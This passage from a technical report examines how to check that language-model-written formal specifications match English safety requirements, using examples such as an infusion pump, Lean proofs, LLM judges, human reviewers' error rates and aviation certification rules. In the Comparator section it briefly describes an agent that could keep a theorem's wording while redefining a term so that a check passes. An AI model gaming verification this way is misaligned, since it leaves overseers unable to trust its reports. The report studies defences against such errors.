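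This check could catch one of the faulty pump formulas but would miss the one that depends on the alarm. Given `G(air → F[0,1](stopped W reset))`, a model might write "when there is air in the line, the pump must within one second be stopped until someone resets it". Translating that sentence back into logic would probably restore the missing "stopped", and the solver would report a difference. The alarm formula would become "when there is air in the line and the alarm is sounding, the pump must stop", which translates back into the same formula. The better the model translates, the more reliably this mistake passes, because the solver never compares either formula with the original requirement.

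Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 227 rules from two Texas legal codes, one on traffic and one on wildlife, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (the developers of both have since released newer models). The two formulas matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. When they differed, a model looked for the faulty step and repeated it with an explanation of the mistake. After up to three repairs, 78% to 86% matched.

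That increase is partly misleading. When Claude did the diagnosis, it attributed the failure to the last translation more than half the time. Repairing that step changes the second formula but not the original, which is the one a company would use. Some of these repairs may have removed false alarms, but they can't have corrected a fault in the original formula.

The researchers used a separate, much smaller language model to compare each rule with its translation back into English. Across all their experiments, it flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and 28% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is faithful, but it can be very weak evidence. When Claude translated the traffic rules, the percentages imply that the small model flagged 15 of 150 rules after repair, and 12 of those 15 had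 passed. The small model also makes mistakes, particularly with legal wording, so these figures are rough.

Twenty-six rules could not be repaired by any method in at least one of the experiments. Some had exceptions, which the models tended to turn into positive rules, and others had numerical limits that depended on another quantity. Both features appear in the pump and dialysis requirements. GPT-5 mini dropped the exceptions to the override rule, and the dialysis machine's limit on air depends on the flow rate.

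Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, called Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, checks which statements a formula implies and which statements imply it. A language model reads the English and writes statements called probes, predicting how each should relate to a faithful formula. A prover then tests those predictions. For the pump, one probe might be "if air arrives while the alarm is silent, the pump stops within one second". The faithful formula implies this probe, but the formula that depends on the alarm does not.

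The prover has to check implications in both directions. The instant-stop formula implies everything the faithful formula does, so checking only its consequences would never reveal that it is too strong. To target likely mistakes, a program makes copies of the English statement with deliberate errors, such as a dropped condition, and the model writes probes that distinguish each copy from the original.

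The method caught 89.6% of the planted errors while wrongly rejecting 3% of the faithful statements. Comparing a back-translation with the original English caught 58.9% at the same false alarm rate. However, fixed rules generated the planted errors, and the probes targeted the same kinds of error. The researchers also tested the method on 384 statements translated by a language model and judged by two experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the method scored 0.77 against the experts and an LLM judge scored 0.58, while the experts scored 0.81 with each other. The method's result is strong, but all the statements were mathematical. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide what experts should review first, and warn against using it to replace them.

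### Comparison with a trusted statement

If there is already a formula that everyone accepts, a solver can test whether the new one is equivalent to it. This would catch all six faulty pump formulas, since each wrongly allows or forbids at least one history.

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest example. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement to be proved. Teams of Claude agents, using an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote about 13 million lines of proof in 11 days. A program called Comparator then confirmed that the theorem was the same as the one in Mathlib.

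Reservoir's *Comparator* page explains the procedure. One file contains the trusted statement, and another contains the statement with its proof. The program builds both in isolation and confirms that every definition the statement relies on is identical in the two files. Without this check, an agent could keep a theorem's wording but change the meaning of a word in it. For the pump, it could define *stopped* as "the controller has sent a stop command", which would be true even if the motor had jammed on. The program also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through Lean's proof checker again.

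The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this comparison for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. But the guarantee holds only if the statement in the trusted file has no human error. The program also can't judge a definition that the trusted file leaves for the solver to fill in. In Reservoir's example, the solver is meant to settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling in "true" or "false", but could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Reservoir requires a further check for such challenges, possibly by a person.

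The Claude agents also wrote and reviewed the statements of about 29,500 intermediate theorems. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. Even if nobody had noticed, Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof of the false lemma, and only the final statement had to match what mathematicians meant. A safety case lacks this protection because each of the pump's 20 or so formulas is a final statement, and a verifier will accept a proof of one that is too weak.

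Fermat's Last Theorem is also unusually easy to state. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra, needs many definitions before anyone can state it. In a discussion of how to write that statement, Johan Commelin suggested that AI might do the proofs but "we still want to do the statement by hand" (Carneiro and Commelin, 2024). Safety requirements are closer to the classification, because terms such as *air* and *stopped* need definitions that fit a particular machine.

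### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge receives the requirement and the formula and reports whether they match. It could catch any of the six faulty formulas, but it is not guaranteed to catch any particular one.

To work out what its approval is worth, let *p* be the share of specifications that are wrong before the check, *d* the share of wrong ones that it detects, and *f* the share of good ones that it rejects by mistake. The check accepts a fraction p(1 − d) of all specifications although they are wrong, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) that are good. The share of accepted specifications that are wrong is therefore

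`p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]`

Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 of its own specifications, all of which compiled. It saw the problem, a few test cases and the specification. Their full set of tests had found 191 of the specifications wrong and 336 good. The judge accepted 49 of the wrong ones and 310 of the good ones, so p is 0.362, d is 0.743 and f is 0.077:

`(0.362 × 0.257) / (0.362 × 0.257 + 0.638 × 0.923) ≈ 0.14`

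The judge reduced the share of wrong specifications from 36% to 14%, which is a useful improvement for a check that costs almost nothing, but about one in seven of the specifications it accepted was still wrong. To bring the share down to 1% while rejecting correct specifications at the same rate, it would have to catch more than 98% of the wrong ones. If only 5% of the specifications had been wrong at the start, the same judge would have reduced the share to 1.4%.

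The formula can also be used to compare the checks that Mohammad and Sheikh tested. The last column below applies their detection rates to a batch in which 36% of specifications are wrong. This is only an illustration, because they measured those rates on mathematics. The false-alarm rate was 2% for type checking and 3% for the other checks.

| Check | Errors caught | Wrong share after the check |
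|---|---|---|
| Type checking | 11.4% | 34% |
| Trying to prove the statement | 41.2% | 26% |
| Translation back into English | 58.9% | 19% |
| LLM judge | 63.3% | 18% |
| Fingerprinting | 89.6% | 6% |

Judges can also review the safety case itself. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) used rules based on established review criteria to test GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, cars and computing. All four models are now several generations old. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and gave advice too general to be much use. The paper concludes that people still have to refine the reviews. Its scores measure how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not how many problems the models detected, so they can't be used in the formula above.

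### When several checks miss the same fault

A company could try to catch the remaining errors by using more judges. The Codex judge missed 25.7% of wrong specifications. If three such judges erred independently, only 1.7% (0.257³) of wrong specifications would get past all three, and the share of accepted specifications that were wrong would fall to about 1.2%.

Multiplying the miss rates like this is valid only if the judges' misses are independent. Suppose instead (the split is invented) that 20% of the wrong specifications contain a misreading that every judge shares, and that each judge independently misses 7% of the rest. Each judge still misses about 26% overall, and using all three only lowers this to 20%, because they all miss the shared misreadings. About 13% of the accepted specifications are still wrong. If the judges' false alarms are independent, the three together also reject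 21% of the good specifications.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some designers of critical systems hoped to make failures extremely rare by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The individual programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

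Agarwal and colleagues' results show a similar pattern in specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 all failed on 95 of the 581 contest problems, compared with about 27 expected from their overall failure rates if their failures were independent. However, they may have made different mistakes on the same problem. A solver comparing their formulas would find such differences, so comparing several translations could still catch many of the 95.

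Researchers have also measured shared errors among judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

`n / (1 + (n − 1)r)`

where *r* is the average correlation. With ten judges and r = 0.21, the result is about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure. Adding more judges of the same sort helps less and less, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five.

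Changing the kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models specialised for marking work against a list of criteria, and found that the two kinds made many of the same errors. The language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem for specifications, because a surprising event can make even excellent forecasters all wrong in the same direction, whereas later events don't affect whether a formula is faithful. None of these judge and forecasting studies measured errors in formal specifications, so a company that wanted to rely on several judges would have to measure the correlation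 on its own requirements.

Fingerprinting has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that enough probes will almost certainly find an error, if the probes are independent and the prover can settle every question. They calculate that 32 probes should miss at most 1% of three common kinds of error, but in the tests the method missed between 6% and 9%. The prover's limitations explain some of the gap, and overlapping probes may explain some too.

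Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A round trip, a set of probes and an LLM judge all depend on a model's reading of English, so a requirement that one model misreads may well cause all three to fail. A solver that checks for contradictions doesn't depend on that reading, and neither does a test history labelled by a nurse.

### What a person has to supply

Parsing, type checking, consistency tests and vacuity tests need no human judgement about what the pump should do, and together they catch one of the six faulty formulas. Round trips, fingerprinting and LLM judges need only the requirement itself, but they rely on a model's interpretation of it. If a sentence has two readings, as with the dialysis machine's limits at exactly 200 mL/min, these checks could approve either.

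Known cases, mutation and comparison with a trusted statement all depend on something a person has already judged correct. Known cases need labelled histories, which a nurse or a pump engineer can provide without knowing temporal logic. In the pump example, five well-chosen histories and a vacuity test would expose every fault. Mutation needs a controller that engineers have good reason to trust. Comparison needs a reference formula, which usually requires a formal methods expert. Experts make mistakes too, and about half of CLEVER's reference specifications contain errors.

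Amrollahi and colleagues say that nobody should use their system's output in medical devices or safety case documentation "without independent review by a qualified formal methods expert", even if it has passed the round trip. This is a precaution, since they didn't test whether such an expert would catch what the solver had missed.

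## How well people find errors in formal specifications

Amrollahi and colleagues' precaution and the whole case for compulsory review rest on the assumption that an expert who reads a faulty formula will notice the fault. Researchers have tested people on reading formal notation since the 1990s, and the results are mostly discouraging. Several audits from 2026 also give some idea of how many errors remain in specifications after experts have approved them.

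### Reading a specification for loopholes

Papers on robotics and AI often recommend temporal logic because, they say, people can understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors. The three researchers therefore tested the claim with 62 adults, most from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

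The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. In each case, participants saw a starting map and a specification that limited how blue could move. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, the same kind of timed logic as the pump formula. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and loses. They each judged 30 cases and were paid for right answers.

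On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

People leaned towards "valid" not only when the specification guaranteed a win, but also when it allowed a loss and that answer was wrong. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suspect that many participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. A specification that allows a loss is too weak for its purpose, so people did worst on the kind of fault that matters most in a safety case.

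The participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only reason they made mistakes.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with the score (0.28). Only 13 people counted as familiar, too few to establish how well experts do, and they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In the experts' defence, Siu and colleagues say that people who work with formal specifications don't necessarily get much practice checking them by hand.

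Reviewing the pump formula is easier in one respect, because the reviewer can compare it phrase by phrase with an English sentence. The game specifications were lists of limits on movement, not translations of "blue wins", and participants had to work out from the map every route those limits allowed. A verifier could do that better than a person, since "blue wins" is easy to define formally. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an expert would misjudge a pump formula. The bias towards approval seems more likely to apply to the pump formula, because both tasks involve looking for something the specification permits but shouldn't.

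### Mistakes that trained readers make

Other researchers have tested people trained in the notation, on tasks closer to ordinary reading. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot) and *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) used Z, a notation that describes a system's states and the operations that change them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) used linear temporal logic, which has the pump formula's operators but no time limits. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), included a version of the logic for histories that end.

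| Study | Participants | Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinter and colleagues | 40 people trained in Z | Draw a conclusion from an "if … then" rule | 2% to 27%, depending on the inference |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | 25 students on a specification course | Work out what a Z specification implies | 11% (symbols), 21% ("if … then" rules), 37% (operations with cases missing) |
| Greenman and colleagues, 2022 | 57 students | Describe a formula in English | 23% |
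| Greenman and colleagues, 2022 | 29 researchers who knew the logic | Describe a formula in English | 15% |
| Greenman and colleagues, follow-up | 24 people, mostly attendees of a research symposium on the logic | Describe a formula in English | 20% |

Almost all the Z users in Vinter and colleagues' experiment could apply a rule when told that its condition was true. For example, given the rule that the pump is stopped if there is air, and told that there is air, 98% would conclude that the pump is stopped. They did worst on average when told that the condition was false. If there is no air, the rule doesn't determine whether the pump is running, but only 73% of answers to questions of this form were correct.

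A reader who makes that mistake could overlook a real fault, such as the prohibition missing from GPT-5 mini's override formula. They would take "if neither condition holds, override is permitted" to imply "otherwise it is forbidden", and approve the formula.

The Z users did better with more experience, and the way a rule was written also affected their accuracy. In one example, a missile's software reports a miss whenever the current and target coordinates differ. Given a report of a hit, the reader has to reason backwards to conclude that the coordinates match. A statistical model fitted to the answers predicts that an expert would fail to reach this conclusion 4.4% of the time. If the rule is rewritten as "if the report is a hit, the coordinates match", the predicted failure rate drops to 0.5%. These figures are rough, because the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in people's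 answers, but a company could rewrite its formulas this way with very little effort.

In Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study, students were 83% correct on a single "if … then" and 66% correct when one was nested inside another. They did worst on operations whose preconditions didn't cover every situation. Faults that leave a specification too weak are similar, because the reader has to notice a case that nobody wrote down.

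Greenman and colleagues began their work after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while explaining temporal logic and nobody in the audience seemed to notice. Among the researchers they later surveyed, the most common mistake in describing formulas involved "always", and most of those who made it read a formula about the present moment as if it applied at every moment. Someone who reads formulas this way could easily take `F[0,1] stopped` to mean "stops within a second and stays stopped", and miss the fault that lets the pump restart. Some students also thought that a formula meaning "whenever red is on, it goes off and then comes on again" meant that red blinks forever. They overlooked the possibility that red never comes on, and a reader can miss a vacuous specification in the same way.

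These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary formulas, because the researchers chose questions that people had trouble with in an earlier round. A misreading also does no harm when the formula is right. But the test formulas were very short, and the readers had no other task.

Different readers also tend to make the same mistakes. In a pilot for the Z experiments, every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of specification into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that teams may overlook such errors in peer review. A second expert may therefore add less than hoped, as a second LLM judge does.

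### Specifications that experts had already approved

Published benchmarks also provide evidence about expert review, since somebody thought their formal statements good enough to release. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) pairs 371 theorems, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, with formal statements in Lean. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet formalisations, judged 204 (56%) unfaithful. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, so anyone who tried to prove them would eventually have become suspicious. The other 100 weren't false but differed in meaning from the textbook theorems, which a successful proof wouldn't have revealed.

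The audit combined proof attempts, an LLM judge and human review. The same method was applied to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60% of the statements in each were unfaithful. *Ground False* attributes this spread mainly to how each benchmark was put together, and the best ones show that care makes a large difference. The audit is a good reason not to treat a formula as a trusted reference merely because experts published it, although faithfulness can be a matter of opinion and these theorems were not safety-critical.

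A more careful group of experts also left errors. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Their team included mathematicians from several fields who had experience with Lean, and they reviewed every statement in depth for missing conditions and wrong edge cases. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra (newer models exist) audit the files. The models found mistakes by the team in 11 of the 50. In another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

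At least 22% of the statements were still wrong after experts had written and reviewed them. The proportion of errors that the manual review caught is unknown, because nobody recorded how many it had removed. Research mathematics is much harder to state than "stops within 1 second", but few pump manufacturers could afford ten months of work by such a team. Once the models had flagged the errors, the mathematicians apparently had no difficulty confirming and fixing them.

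### Reviewing what a model wrote

Two audits from 2026 come closest to the situation a regulator would face, in which experts check specifications written by a language model. Both recorded which check found each error, but they were not controlled experiments with a known number of planted faults.

A coding agent running GPT-5.3-Codex wrote most of the 1,006 specifications in Xie and colleagues' VeriContest benchmark, and at least two experts reviewed each problem. This review found 45 specifications that needed correction. The researchers then ran the specifications on wrong outputs and found 60 more that were too weak, and further manual review found another 27. The initial review therefore caught about 34% of the 132 faulty specifications found in total, and the true share would be lower if any remain.

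One of the faults was in the specification of a program that reports the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The specification omitted the rule that each position must be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. No human reader had thought to try that answer.

The results look better in Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *AuXSpec* (a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested specifications against faulty code). One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, reviewed 300 specifications of contest problems, written mainly by the model Kimi-K3. Others tried to prove theorems about the same specifications, such as that a reference program satisfied them. The review found 12 (86%) of the 14 specification errors that the two efforts found together.

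That percentage leaves out errors that both efforts missed. The proof attempts provide a separate check on the reviewer's detection rate. They exposed five errors, three of which the reviewer had caught. This suggests a rate of 60%, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Some of the gap between the two audits probably comes from the order of the checks. The VeriContest experts read specifications that nobody had yet tested on wrong outputs. The 300 in *AuXSpec* had already passed such tests and several LLM judges, so most of the faults that are easy for a machine to find but hard for a person to see were already gone. Many of the remaining faults were misunderstandings of the problem. In nine cases the model had written two versions of the same condition, one for proofs and one for tests, with the same misreading in both. A proof that the two versions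 agreed would have succeeded despite the mistake, so a person had to find it by rereading the English problem description.

People's general impressions of a specification are less useful. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in ACSL, a specification notation for C programs, rated specifications of real functions from one to five for how well they captured the intended behaviour. Model-written specifications and the reference versions got about the same ratings. These ratings can't show whether the specifications were equally good or the students couldn't tell the difference, and a reviewer's signature has the same limitation.

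### Examples, counterexamples and plain language

If unaided reading is unreliable, a reviewer might do better with concrete examples. The symposium experts in Greenman and colleagues' follow-up gave wrong descriptions of formulas 20% of the time, but were wrong only 8% of the time when asked whether one particular history satisfied a formula. (A yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck, so the real difference is smaller.)

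How much examples help depends a lot on who chooses them. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a sequel to the capture-the-flag experiment with 55 people, who could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group drew their own example routes before answering, a second group did the same and a program told them whether each route satisfied the specification, and a control group just answered. The groups scored 66%, 67% and 62% respectively, where guessing would give 50%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took.

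The rules of the exercise may explain why it didn't help. To answer "valid", participants had to supply three routes that satisfied the specification and won. When a specification allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had understood the formula well enough to find examples, but three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. One participant looked for losing routes instead, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A pump reviewer could similarly look for ways the pump could push air into the patient without violating the formula.

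A solver can search for such cases without the fatigue a person would feel, and Hurley and colleagues suggest building tools that show people edge cases automatically. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) offers some anecdotal support. It describes logicians writing formulas for dangerous driving situations with a tool that generates example histories from a formula. The paper reports that the tool was useful to beginners and also helped the logicians correct their own drafts, but it doesn't count the errors the tool exposed.

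A further step is to stop asking the reviewer to read formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person narrows down the candidate formulas, which can number in the millions, by labelling example histories, as a nurse could for the pump. They also answer questions in ordinary language where they can. The error rates for reading notation don't apply, because the person compares each history with what they want the system to do. A single wrong label could eliminate the right formula, though, so a company would want to ask about important cases more than once.

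There is less evidence that plain-language restatements help. Participants in the first capture-the-flag experiment liked the indented English, but it didn't make them more accurate. It was nearly a symbol-by-symbol translation, though, and a restatement that spelled out a formula's consequences might work better.

Language models can help reviewers by pointing out suspicious parts of a specification. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared models' verdicts on generated specifications with those of three human annotators. It recommends using models to flag likely problems for people to review, but not to make the final decision. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example of an error that models can find. A formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős required m, rather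 than n, to be non-zero. A tired expert could miss this even after several readings.

Such help brings the risk that reviewers will defer to the machine. The capture-the-flag experiments didn't vary who or what had supposedly written a specification, so they can't show how much people trust a model's work. But the participants leaned towards approval even without a model's persuasive explanation beside the formula. A company could reduce the risk by having the reviewer read the requirement and write down some histories that it forbids before seeing the formula or the model's comments. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that approving is no longer the easy answer.

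### How much a reviewer adds

When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, 49 of the 359 it accepted (about 14%) were wrong. As an illustration, suppose a person then reviews all 359 and rejects no correct ones. If they catch half of the wrong specifications, about 7% of those that remain are wrong. If they catch 34%, the detection rate from VeriContest, the share is about 9%. If they miss the same errors as the model, they catch none of the 49 and the share stays at 14%. To bring it down to 1%, they would have to catch 46 of the 49.

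Opponents of compulsory review can fairly say that it looks like a weak safeguard, because researchers who know temporal logic misdescribe between a seventh and a fifth of short formulas, and careful teams approve statements that turn out to be wrong. Supporters can reply that most of this evidence concerns people reading without help, which is a poor way to review anything. The audits favor the supporters' reply. In VeriContest, running specifications on wrong outputs found more weak specifications than the initial expert review did. Models also found errors in the *Annals* statements that the mathematicians had missed. But people still had to confirm those errors and find the misreadings in *AuXSpec* that the tests and judges had not caught.

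Requiring an expert only to read and sign the formula would therefore probably add little protection. There is a better case for requiring the expert to work through the results of the automated checks, settle each disagreement against the English requirement, and add forbidden histories of their own. This is still an inference from contest problems and mathematics, but a manufacturer could test it on its own requirements by planting faults among the formulas it sends for review, as it would to measure its automated checks. Even 20 planted faults would be informative. If a reviewer caught them all, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the reviewer would catch at least 86% of similar faults.

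## Aviation rules for formal requirements and for tools

A supplement to DO-178C, the main guidance for getting aircraft software approved, has a rule for engineers who translate a requirement into logic and then rely on a proof. The rule predates language models, but its wording doesn't depend on who or what did the translating. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, finished DO-178C in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

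Under DO-178C, manufacturers give the regulator evidence that they have met a list of objectives, which is not quite the same as writing a safety case. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the safety argument that the list implies. The argument depends heavily on the requirements being right. A separate process identifies the hazards and sets requirements to control them, and DO-178C covers only whether the software meets those requirements. Holloway and Graydon warn that a manufacturer can follow the guidance and end up with a correct implementation of bad requirements.

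### What "with independence" means

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E, the lowest, has no objectives. The higher levels add objectives and require engineers to meet more of them "with independence". According to Holloway and Graydon, Level B adds 13 objectives of this kind.

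Several of the 13 concern the steps from one set of requirements to the next. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that engineers refine the system requirements into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements for each component. At Levels A and B, someone independent must confirm that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and the low-level requirements with the high-level ones.

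LDRA, which sells verification tools, summarises the official explanation of independence in its white paper *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. Someone other than the item's developer must do the checking, but that person can work for the same company and report to the same manager. This is the weakest degree of independence described earlier. It is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and the verification. The same concern applies to a model that writes both the code and the specification from one reading.

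LDRA adds that a tool can replace the second person if it provides an equivalent check. But a language model used to check another model's work comes under the rules for tools if nobody checks its verdicts.

### A conservative formula

The formal methods supplement, DO-333, applies when a manufacturer wants to use formal analysis in place of some of its testing. Joyce (2011), who served on the subgroup that wrote the draft, quoted its main provisions in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*. Under the draft, engineers who translate a requirement into formal notation for analysis should use "review or analysis" to show that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement.

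A representation is conservative if whatever is true of it is also true of the thing it represents. Analysing it may give pessimistic results but never unsound ones. Joyce gave the example of a controller that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. Suppose engineers simplify their model of it by leaving out y. If they do this one way, the power in the model always stays off after z until the next x. That is false of the real controller, so they could use the model to prove that a wire is dead when it is live. Another way of leaving out y is conservative and avoids this false conclusion.

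The pump formula that requires a stop only while the alarm is sounding is not conservative, because a pump whose alarm fails can satisfy it and still violate the requirement. The instant-stop formula is also wrong, but it is conservative, because any pump that satisfies it also satisfies the requirement. The aviation rule therefore excludes formulas that are too weak but allows those that are too strong.

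That holds when the formula is a goal that the design has to meet, but the safe direction reverses when engineers use the formula as a premise. For example, they might assume the instant-stop formula and use it to prove that no more than 0.05 mL of air passes the sensor after it detects a bubble. At the invented pump's fastest setting, 1,000 mL an hour, a motor that takes 0.3 seconds to halt could push through about 0.08 mL. The proof would be valid, but its conclusion would be false. The dialysis machine's pressure margin was this kind of premise. A formula used as a goal in one proof and a premise in another has to be faithful, because an error in either direction could hide a hazard.

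According to a note in the draft, review may be difficult if the gap between the English and the formula is too large. Joyce's more basic worry was that it wasn't clear what would count as an acceptable way to show that a representation is conservative. DO-333 therefore gives regulators a good test for a generated formula, but less help in deciding whether a manufacturer has passed it.

### Who has to check the translation

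DO-333 has a separate objective for correct translation. *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), an aid for reviewing aircraft software, includes it as the question "Is requirements formalization correct?" and applies it at Levels A to D. For some other objectives, such as compliance with the system requirements, the checklist has a second question about whether somebody has verified the point independently, but it has none for formalisation. If the checklist reflects DO-333 accurately, engineers must show that a formula is conservative at all four levels, and the person who wrote the formula can do this even at Level A.

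A formula can also be the requirement itself. In one of AdaCore's scenarios, engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts (preconditions and postconditions) in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, and claim credit for reduced testing. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, argues that such contracts are accurate, consistent and verifiable by design. Moy manages SPARK at AdaCore and has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim is narrow. "Accurate" means precise and unambiguous, and a contract with an extra "∧ alarm" is both. Moy doesn't claim that contracts automatically meet the objective that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. The extra condition would violate that objective, which someone other than the developer has to check at Levels A and B.

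The same formula may therefore need an independent reader or not, depending on whether engineers treat it as a requirement or as a translation of one. That distinction makes little sense for generated formulas, because the model can mistranslate the English just as badly in either case. A manufacturer would do better to have an independent person read both.

Neither route requires a formal methods expert. The clause that Joyce quotes doesn't specify who should do the review, and independence, as LDRA describes it, depends on who did the work, not on the checker's training. A domain expert who couldn't read temporal logic might satisfy the rule as written, but would struggle to demonstrate that the formula is conservative unless a tool translated it into histories or restricted English.

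The clause also allows analysis instead of review, so a tool could in principle do the checking. But another clause that Joyce quotes requires engineers to assess any tool that supports formal analysis and to qualify it where necessary.

### When a tool needs qualification

DO-330, a companion document, sets out how to qualify software tools. A manufacturer needs to qualify a tool when it replaces, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification is meant to show that the tool deserves at least as much confidence as the work it replaced. If somebody verifies everything the tool produces, the manufacturer can rely on that check instead, because it covers the tool's mistakes in the same way as an engineer's.

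How much evidence a tool needs depends partly on the harm it could do. Holloway and Graydon quote three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the manufacturer also uses its output to justify skipping some other verification or development work.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the manufacturer doesn't use it to justify skipping other work.

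A language model that writes specifications could arguably fall under any of the three criteria. If another program generates the pump's code from the formula, the first criterion is closest, because a mistake in the formula becomes a mistake in the software. If engineers prove that handwritten code satisfies the formula and then cancel some tests, the second fits better. If they still run all the tests, the third fits better.

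TQL-5 is the least demanding of the five qualification levels. For Level D software, tools under the first criterion need TQL-4 and the others need TQL-5. Tools for more critical software can need a stricter level. At TQL-5, the manufacturer must define what the tool has to do in the project, install it correctly, verify that the installed tool does it, and control which version its engineers use. TQL-4 adds detailed requirements for the tool itself, with evidence that its algorithms are accurate and that the program satisfies those requirements.

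For a language model, the main requirement at TQL-5 might be that each formula it writes is a conservative representation of the English. If experts judged 300 of its translations and found none too weak, the error rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for planted faults. But at a rate of 1%, a pump specified by 20 formulas would still have an 18% chance of having at least one that is too weak. The experts would also have read 300 formulas to avoid reading 20. Testing the model this way would make more sense for a company that generates thousands of formulas from similar requirements.

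ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes AI results as probabilistic and a poor fit for a process designed for predictable tools. The slides also raise questions about how the developer trained the AI and whether anyone can estimate its error rates or explain its decisions. They conclude that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

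Unpredictability is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. A company can freeze a model's weights and switch off random sampling, so that the same prompt normally produces the same formula. This would reduce the variation between runs that Ma and colleagues found. But a model with consistent output can still mistranslate a requirement, and at TQL-4 nobody knows how to show that the "algorithm" by which it translates English is accurate.

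NASA's FRET would be a more promising candidate for qualification because it uses fixed templates to turn restricted English into logic, which makes its output predictable. A company could have a language model draft the restricted English and qualify only FRET. Because the model's output is unpredictable, an engineer would check every sentence against the original requirement.

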